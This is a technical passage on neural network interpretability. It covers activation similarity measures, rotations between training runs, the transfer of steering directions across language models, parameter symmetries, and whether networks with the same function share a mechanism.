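Rotating a network's activations or multiplying all of them by one number does not change the score, and the two networks can have different numbers of neurons. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, point out the known weaknesses that a few high-variance directions can dominate the score and that wider or deeper networks can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they represent.

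Rescaling individual neurons can change CKA. In the ReLU network from the first section, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) give the activations (3, 2) and (0, 4), which have a cosine of 0.55. If we multiply the incoming weights of neuron 1 by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the activations become (30, 2) and (0, 4), and their cosine falls to 0.07.

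In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study networks with one hidden layer. Besides rescaling, they allow duplicated neurons and extra neurons whose effects on the output cancel. They correlate the table of inner products with a fixed reference table, such as one from brain recordings. If the test inputs are few compared with their dimension, as is common with images, then with enough spare ReLU neurons the correlation can be as close to 1 or −1 as we like, for any function and almost any reference. For ten test inputs, 44 spare neurons are enough.

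Theiss and colleagues also show that choosing the weights with the smallest norm can remove this freedom. Under conditions on the function and the number of neurons, the useless neurons disappear, and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. All minimum-norm networks with the same function then have the same table. Weight decay pushes training toward smaller norms, so activations may be more informative in trained networks than in the worst case.

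### Fitting a rotation between training runs

CKA shows that two sets of activations are similar up to a rotation, but it doesn't give the rotation, which we need to move a particular feature from one network to another. Let X and Y hold the activations of two networks on the same inputs, with one row for each input. The Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection Q that minimizes ‖XQ − Y‖. If XᵀY has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the solution is Q = UVᵀ. The fit is exact only if X and Y have the same inner products between rows, by the Gram matrix argument from the section on rotations.

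McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, fitted such rotations between nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. A sparse autoencoder trained on one run failed on the others, and at most layers its reconstructions were worse than using the average activation. After one rotation for each pair of runs at each layer, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The fitted rotations were as far from the identity as random ones, so the coordinates of different runs do not correspond.

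However, good reconstruction is weak evidence that individual features correspond. When McCann ran the same test on a tiny transformer trained on bracket sequences, the autoencoder explained 98% to 99% of the variance of the rotated activations, but also 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance. A more demanding test is whether a feature becomes active on the same tokens in both runs. On Pythia-70m, the average correlation rose from less than 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it.

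McCann also found that when each run had its own autoencoder, about 99% of the features at the middle layers had a close match in other runs without any rotation, with an average cosine above 0.9. This is hard to explain, because if the runs differed by a random rotation, the same feature would usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights and moved little during training, in which case we could learn little about the language models from the matches.

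Zhou and colleagues tested whether a rotation carries information that the receiving model can use. They compared small language models, each trained on separate texts in a single language. For each pair of languages, they fitted a rotation on the activations for several thousand translated sentences and used it to find the translations of new ones. The rotation found the right sentence 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. A general linear map with an added constant reduced the squared error further but found the right sentence only 81.4% of the time, probably because it distorts angles. CKA was 0.713 before and after the rotation, so it could not have shown that the unrotated activations were useless for this task.

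Zhou and colleagues then took the English model's activations for a country's name, rotated them, and inserted them into a model for another language as it completed a sentence such as "The capital of France is". The inserted country's capital became more likely in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language. Activations from the receiving model itself achieved this in 76% to 98% of cases, random activations in about half, and unrotated English activations in fewer than half. They had derived the rotation from whole sentences, not from facts about capitals, so it carried over to a new task. But the capital could become more likely without becoming the model's answer, and the measure would still count this as a success. They also chose, for each language, the starting layer for the replacement that gave the best results.

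The most direct test of transferring directions comes from Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they computed the direction in a model's residual stream that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Adding this direction to the activations is a form of steering. They fitted rotations on 6,000 words between 17 language models from five families, and tested them on 300 other words. For each test word, they compared the effects of the rotated direction on about 2,500 other words with the effects of the receiving model's own direction:

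| Map between models | Correlation of effects, middle layers | Correlation of effects, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on mismatched words | 0 or less | 0 or less |

The rotation does about 92% as well as the best linear map. Most of the gap disappears if the map can also adjust for the variance along each model's directions, so the models differ mainly by a rotation and some stretching along axes.

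Directions from models trained only on text also worked in a model that processes both text and images. Murphy and Brostow gave this model two photographs of the same object side by side. In one half of the picture, they subtracted the direction for that object and added the direction for another. The model's output named the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests. Transfer was much weaker for image classifiers not trained on text. A rotated direction from a language model had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction, though even the best linear map reached only 27%.

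Normalisation partly explains why rotations work so well. Murphy and Brostow prove that it leaves only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling as possible changes of basis in the residual stream, so the angles between directions within one model are meaningful. But this does not explain why two separately trained models have similar angles, and replacing the normalisation in a small image classifier did not reduce the share of the effect that a rotation could transfer. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the models learn similar relations between concepts because they learn from the same world.

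A related idea is that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions, so networks that solve them must become alike. Theiss and colleagues object that networks with enough spare neurons need not become alike, because their activations can vary widely whatever function they compute. The similarity between trained models must then depend on which solutions training selects, not just on the task.

To transfer a direction from one model to another, researchers should fit a rotation on examples that both models can process, rather than copy the direction coordinate by coordinate. When McCann copied three steering directions coordinate by coordinate from one Pythia-70m run to others, the directions changed the other runs' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's. After fitting the rotation, researchers should test the rotated direction's effect in the receiving model.

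Two networks can have the same activations, up to a rotation, and still produce them with different parts. McCann compared four pairs of the tiny bracket transformers, after aligning their weights as well as possible through reordering, rescaling and rotation. The networks in each pair shared their input and output weights and had nearly the same outputs. McCann then disabled each attention head and hidden layer in turn and measured how much the loss rose. These increases had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 between the two networks, so a part's importance in one was a poor guide to its importance in the other.

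## Whether one orbit is one mechanism

Whether pairs of networks like McCann's share a mechanism depends on what a mechanism is. The simplest proposal based on symmetries is that two networks have the same mechanism exactly when they are in the same orbit.

### Labels and units

The first half of the proposal rests on two premises. The first is that a mechanism does not depend on how we number its parts or what units we measure them in. An engine works the same way whether we measure its pistons in inches or centimetres. The second premise is that reordering and rescaling change only the numbering and the units.

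Anyone who thinks that the number of the unit representing a grandmother's face belongs to the mechanism will reject the first premise. The second is easier to test. The neuron a·ReLU(wx) computes ReLU(x) both with (w, a) = (1, 1) and with (10, 0.1). If we make the same change to both versions, they stop agreeing:

| Change to the weights | Output at x = 1, from (1, 1) | Output at x = 1, from (10, 0.1) |
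|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.05 to both | 1.10 | 1.51 |
| Round both to a multiple of 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| One gradient step towards 2·ReLU(x), learning rate 0.1 | 1.21 | 11.01 |

Rounding has the same effect in real networks. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues, 2019) rescaled an image classifier so that the weights of its different neurons covered similar ranges. The rescaling left accuracy at full precision unchanged at 71.70%, but with weights and activations rounded to 8 bits, it raised accuracy from 0.11% to 69.91%. The rounding used one grid of values for a whole layer, so if one neuron's weights reach 128 and another's stay below 0.5, all of the second neuron's weights round to zero. Rotations also change accuracy after rounding. *SpinQuant* (2024) tried 100 random rotations of the language model LLaMA-2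 7B, and after rounding to 4 bits, the best rotated version was 13 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

Further training can even take two networks from one orbit to different orbits. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, studied eight ReLU neurons that learn to imitate a single target neuron. All eight start with the same direction and contribute equally to the output. If their scales also match, they all turn towards the target and each ends up contributing an eighth of it. If instead one neuron starts with a large outgoing weight and small incoming weights, and the other seven start the opposite way, that one neuron learns the whole target and the contributions of the others shrink to zero. The two starting networks differ only by rescaling, and both runs converge to the same function.

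This happens because a neuron's direction turns at a rate proportional to a/‖w‖. In Wang's main example, this ratio is about 256 for the favoured neuron and 1/256 for the others, so the favoured neuron initially turns about 65,000 times as fast. Once it has learned the target, almost no error remains to turn the others, which still point the wrong way. Training therefore reduces their contributions to zero. Wang proves this for normally distributed inputs, starting angles of up to 60 degrees and a large enough difference in scale.

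A good reply to all these examples is that they apply the same yardstick to weights with different units. In the first row of changes, a step of 0.05 for both weights of the first neuron corresponds to steps of 0.5 and 0.005 for the second. With those steps the second neuron outputs 10.5 · 0.105 = 1.10, just like the first. More generally, Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) argue in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that flatness and the path of gradient flow seem to depend on the choice of coordinates only because people leave out the metric, the rule for measuring small changes to the weights. If we convert the metric along with the weights, neither changes. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) similarly objects to comparing flatness in two parameter spaces as if both had the same metric. The rounding results fit this reply, since when each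 neuron had its own grid, the image classifier kept an accuracy of 70.65% at 8 bits without any rescaling.

But Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish a change of coordinates from a symmetry. In a change of coordinates, the new weights belong to a new space with its own metric. Under a symmetry, both settings of the weights are points in the same space, and they leave that case to future work. Two saved networks loaded into the same training program fall under the second case, because the program uses the same metric for both. *Path-SGD* (2015) points out that rescaled copies of a network can compute very different functions after a single ordinary gradient step. It proposes an update rule that keeps them rescaled copies of each other, but most training doesn't use such a rule.

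The second premise therefore holds for a network that runs with fixed weights at high precision. Claims about fine-tuning, rounding or damage to the weights also depend on the network's position within its orbit. For a ReLU neuron, ‖w‖² − a² gives this position.

### Different orbits without different mechanisms

The other half of the proposal fails more easily. Here are three networks that compute 3·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂):

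- one neuron with incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 3;
- two neurons with incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weights 2 and 1;
- the single neuron plus a dead neuron with incoming weights (5, −7) and outgoing weight 0.

The last two are in different orbits. The first has a different width, so its weights are in a different space, even though deleting a neuron that does nothing hardly changes how a network works.

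We can fix this by simplifying each network before comparing orbits. We delete dead neurons and merge neurons whose incoming weights point in the same direction. To merge them, we rescale them so that their incoming weights match, then add their outgoing weights. All three networks then reduce to the first one.

The same simplification reduces both of Wang's networks to the target neuron itself. In one, the eight neurons that share the target are copies of one neuron, so they merge into one. In the other, seven neurons are dead in the limit and one remains. The networks still respond differently to damage, since deleting one neuron removes an eighth of the output in the first and either all or none of it in the second.

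These two rules do not always find the smallest network. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, a pair of neurons can compute any linear function z. The outputs of three such pairs, with z equal to x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, sum to zero. None of the six neurons is dead and no two have incoming weights in the same direction, so neither rule applies, but a network with no neurons computes the same function.

Requiring the smallest possible network instead can remove too much. Of the two earlier bilinear layers for x₁² − x₂², one squares each input and subtracts, and the other multiplies x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂. The smallest layer has one neuron, so reducing the first layer to it would replace two squarings with one multiplication. We can't treat this replacement as mere cleanup, because we want to know whether it changes the mechanism. Minimal size also doesn't always leave a single orbit. The earlier outputs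 (x₁ + x₂)² and x₂(x₁ + x₂) need at least two bilinear neurons, and two-neuron layers in different orbits compute them.

### Rival criteria

Researchers have used at least three other criteria for sameness. The strictest and the loosest readings of "mechanism" disagree even on tiny examples:

| Criterion | Rescaled neuron | Neuron split 2 + 1 or 1.5 + 1.5 | Two squares or one product |
|---|---|---|---|
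| Same function | same | same | same |
| Same orbit | same | different | different |
| Same response to interventions on single neurons | same | different | different |
| Same abstract algorithm | same | same, if copies count as one part | depends on the algorithm and the allowed maps |

Under the first criterion, "mechanism" means the same as "function". This is enough to detect whether a network's behaviour has changed, but it doesn't answer the original question.

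An intervention changes something inside the network while it runs, for example by switching off a neuron. In the split network, switching off one neuron removes two thirds or one third of the output if the outgoing weights are 2 and 1, but half if both are 1.5. At the input (3, 1), the layer with two squares outputs 8 normally and −1 or 9 with one neuron off. The layer with one product outputs 0 when its only working neuron is off. These differences disappear if we intervene only on whole hidden layers. To use this criterion, we therefore have to decide what counts as a part.

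The last criterion usually relies on causal abstraction. A network implements an algorithm in this sense if some map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, any network implements any algorithm if the map is unrestricted.

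The two layers for x₁² − x₂² show how a flexible map can do this. Suppose the inputs are positive, and let h₁ = x₁² and h₂ = x₂² be the activations of the layer that squares. We want to pass it off as a layer that computes s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂ and multiplies them. The map is

s = √h₁ + √h₂, d = √h₁ − √h₂.

At (3, 1), this gives s = 4 and d = 2. To test the claim, we set s to 7, its value at (5, 2), and keep d at 2. Translating s and d back gives h₁ = 4.5² = 20.25 and h₂ = 2.5² = 6.25. The layer then outputs 14, which is the product 7·2 that the multiplying algorithm would give. Every other such test succeeds too. A linear map could not compute s from h₁ and h₂, because x₁ + x₂ is not a linear combination of x₁² and x₂².

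Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. They used flexible maps to match randomly initialised models to an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy, even though such models cannot do the task. Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but this assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways.

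Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They accept that equivalence depends on the chosen level of detail. To estimate it for two networks, they make variants of each by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour, then use linear maps to check whether a network resembles its own variant more than it resembles the other network. A score of 1 means that the variant and the other network are equally close on average, and 0 means that the variant is always closer.

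They tested this on transformers built to check whether a list is a reordering of the numbers 1 to 10. Four algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the two groups. So whether two of the sorting networks have "the same algorithm" depends on whether different ways of sorting count as different algorithms.

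The same issue arises with networks trained on modular addition. Earlier researchers distinguished "clock" and "pizza" networks by how their neurons combine the two numbers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from several remainders. For example, in a pizza network for addition modulo 59, neurons with frequency 15 respond to numbers about 4 (59/15) apart. The paper finds the same pattern in a clock network, so the two kinds share an algorithm even though their neurons combine the numbers differently.

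### Implementation charts

Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, compares mechanisms by the small changes that each allows in a network's predictions. The main example is again modular addition, done either with a lookup table or with a shared rule. The comparison has three steps:

1. Fix the predictions. For each pair of numbers (a, b), the network gives every possible answer y a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With p possible answers there are p scores, but adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities, so only p − 1 directions matter.
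2. Choose which parameters may change and which constraints must stay in place. This choice gives an implementation chart, a map from small parameter changes to changes in the scores.
3. Count the independent directions in which very small parameter changes can move the predictions. This number, the rank of the chart's derivative, is the active dimension.

A lookup table has a separate list of scores for each of the p² pairs, so its active dimension is p²(p − 1). The shared rule has one list k and gives answer y the score k(y − a − b), with the subtraction done modulo p, so its active dimension is p − 1. For p = 3 the dimensions are 18 and 2, and for p = 113, as in the earlier grokking experiment, they are 1,430,128 and 112. We can make the network more confident about 1 + 2 alone if it uses the lookup table, but raising k(0) in the shared rule makes it more confident about every sum.

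Lžičař obtains the smaller number from a general formula that counts orbits of questions and answers instead of weights. Adding s to a and t to b gives another question, and adding s + t to y keeps y − a − b unchanged. These shifts can turn any question into any other, so the questions form one orbit. The question–answer pairs form p orbits, one for each value of y − a − b. A shared rule has one free score for each orbit of pairs, but adding the same constant to all the scores for an orbit of questions doesn't change the probabilities. The active dimension is therefore the number of orbits of pairs minus the number of orbits of questions, here p − 1. The formula holds for any finite group, provided that the predictions respect its symmetry and give every answer a nonzero probability.

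If a chart lets all the weights vary, its active dimension is the same everywhere on an orbit, because a symmetry only rewrites the same changes in other coordinates. But different charts for the same network can have different active dimensions. For example, if all the weights can vary in the two layers for x₁² − x₂² discussed earlier, each layer can move in three directions: x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². If only the outgoing weights can vary, the layer with two squares can move in two directions and the layer with one product in one. More generally, Lžičař states that predictions alone never determine the active dimension.

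The experiments on trained networks show that the dimension can be measured but is not very informative by itself. For p = 5, 7 and 11, ordinary networks with all weights free had active dimensions of 100, 294 and 1,210, and networks built around the shared rule had 4, 6 and 10, as predicted. But Lžičař also got 4, 6 and 10 from the ordinary networks by keeping only the directions that the shared rule allows. As a control, Lžičař measured untrained networks for p = 5 and 7 and found the same dimensions as in the trained ones. The dimensions therefore reflect the architecture and the chosen chart, and are not evidence that training found a shared rule.

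A second experiment used transformers whose mechanism is known because the compiler Tracr produced their weights from short programs. Two programs detect the letter a followed by b, one with a joint rule and the other by combining two separate checks. They give the same output on every sequence of up to four letters. For four intermediate steps of these programs, Lžičař tried to predict the effect of switching off the pair of internal directions the compiler used. Each candidate chart could vary the strength of two directions independently. On sequences not used for fitting, the compiler's pair had essentially zero error, while the other named pairs had relative errors of at least 0.67. The best of 500 random pairs had much lower errors than those, between 0.009 and 0.058 depending on the step.

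The controls limit what we can conclude from this experiment. At the programs' final outputs, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's pair. When Lžičař allowed the two directions in a pair to mix freely, nearly all random pairs also matched it at three of the four intermediate steps. The response to be predicted also came from the compiler's pair. Nobody has such a list of directions for an ordinary trained network. An analyst has to propose a chart based on other evidence, such as the architecture or earlier interventions, because neither the predictions nor the weights supply one.

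### Several explanations for the same weights

Even if we settle all questions about symmetry by choosing one normal form for each orbit, the fixed weights may still have more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that we can list every possible explanation of certain kinds.

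A search for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is removed, found 85 that compute XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. A second search started with two candidate algorithms for XOR and tested places in the network where their variables might be. Both algorithms passed the intervention tests perfectly, with a total of 159 different placements.

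Reordering or rescaling the network turns each circuit into one that works equally well, so every network in the orbit has the same 85 circuits. Passing to the quotient therefore removes the ambiguity in the weights but leaves the ambiguity about which circuit explains the network. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

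One cause of the problem is that the circuit test accepts any part of the network that can do the job alone, even if the full network relies mostly on something else. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also account for the parts left out, but they doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would leave only one. They also consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique, since a second explanation may be harmless if it lets us predict and control the network as well as the first.

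Different circuits can also be different samples of one mechanism. For *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a simple copying task, using words of different frequency. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and even repeated runs on words of similar frequency gave different circuits. But connections found for one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the text when given one cue and answer from memory when given another. The tests found two different computations in these transformers.

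*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits obtained by varying defensible choices in the analysis were not functionally interchangeable. Differences between circuits therefore need to be tested, for example by running each circuit on the inputs of the others, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

The same question arises for small groups of neurons in pretrained language models. The company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from a model changes its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, produced similar changes in three smaller models and tested how many of the neurons are necessary. The questions had two steps, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone,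 "Who is the main character?". With all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons tested, the results were:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where all 12 neurons flip the preferred answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions where 12 random neurons do | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips it | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
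| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each flip it | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Two separate subsets that each change the answer are not necessarily two mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly add up, and the answer flips when their sum exceeds the model's original preference for the right answer. If each of 12 neurons contributes 1 and the preference is 4, any five neurons flip the answer, and we can choose two groups of five that don't overlap. If the preference is 8, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Yavuz's data fit this pattern, with separate subsets for 13 of 15 questions with a preference below 4 but for only 4 of 13 with a stronger one, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. These counts cover only the 12 selected neurons, and other neurons in the model might do the same job.

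Yavuz's other experiment suggests that such groups may include neurons the model needs but doesn't use to tell one answer from another. In a still smaller model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero weakened the preference for the right capital city by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because these activations were nearly constant across questions.

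### Checking three statements

A statement about a network is well defined on the quotient if, within each orbit, it is true of every network or of none. We can check this for three typical statements. The first two are about the ReLU network from the first section, 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(3x₁ − x₂).

The statement "Neuron 2 matters most, because it has the largest incoming weights" is not well defined, because swapping or rescaling the neurons can make it false. We can make it well defined by describing the neurons by their directions and measuring their size by the invariant |a|·‖w‖. This size is 4.47 for the neuron that responds to x₁ + 2x₂ and 3.16 for the other, which reverses the original ranking.

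Giving the neuron that responds to x₁ + 2x₂ its activation from the input (2, 1) raises the output at (1, 1) from 8 to 10. This claim is well defined under reordering and rescaling. In the original network, the activation rises from 3 to 4 and the outgoing weight is 2. After the rescaling by 10, the activation rises from 30 to 40 and the outgoing weight is 0.2, so the output again rises by 2. Yavuz's replacements are also well defined in this sense. The claim that adding 1 to the activation raises the output by 2 is not, because after the rescaling the output rises by only 0.2. For an attention head without rotary encoding, replacing the whole query is well defined, but replacing one coordinate of it is not, because an invertible map can mix the coordinates.

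**"This network computes XOR with the following algorithm."** Whether this statement is well defined on the orbit depends on how we translate activations into the algorithm's zeros and ones. Suppose every activation above 0.5 counts as 1. A neuron with activations 0 and 0.8 can then represent a logic gate, but if we halve its incoming weights and double its outgoing ones, its activations become 0 and 0.4, which both count as 0. If we can place the threshold anywhere, we can rescale it with the activations, and the statement is well defined. The stronger statement that the network implements only this algorithm is then also well defined, and it is false throughout the orbit of the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues.
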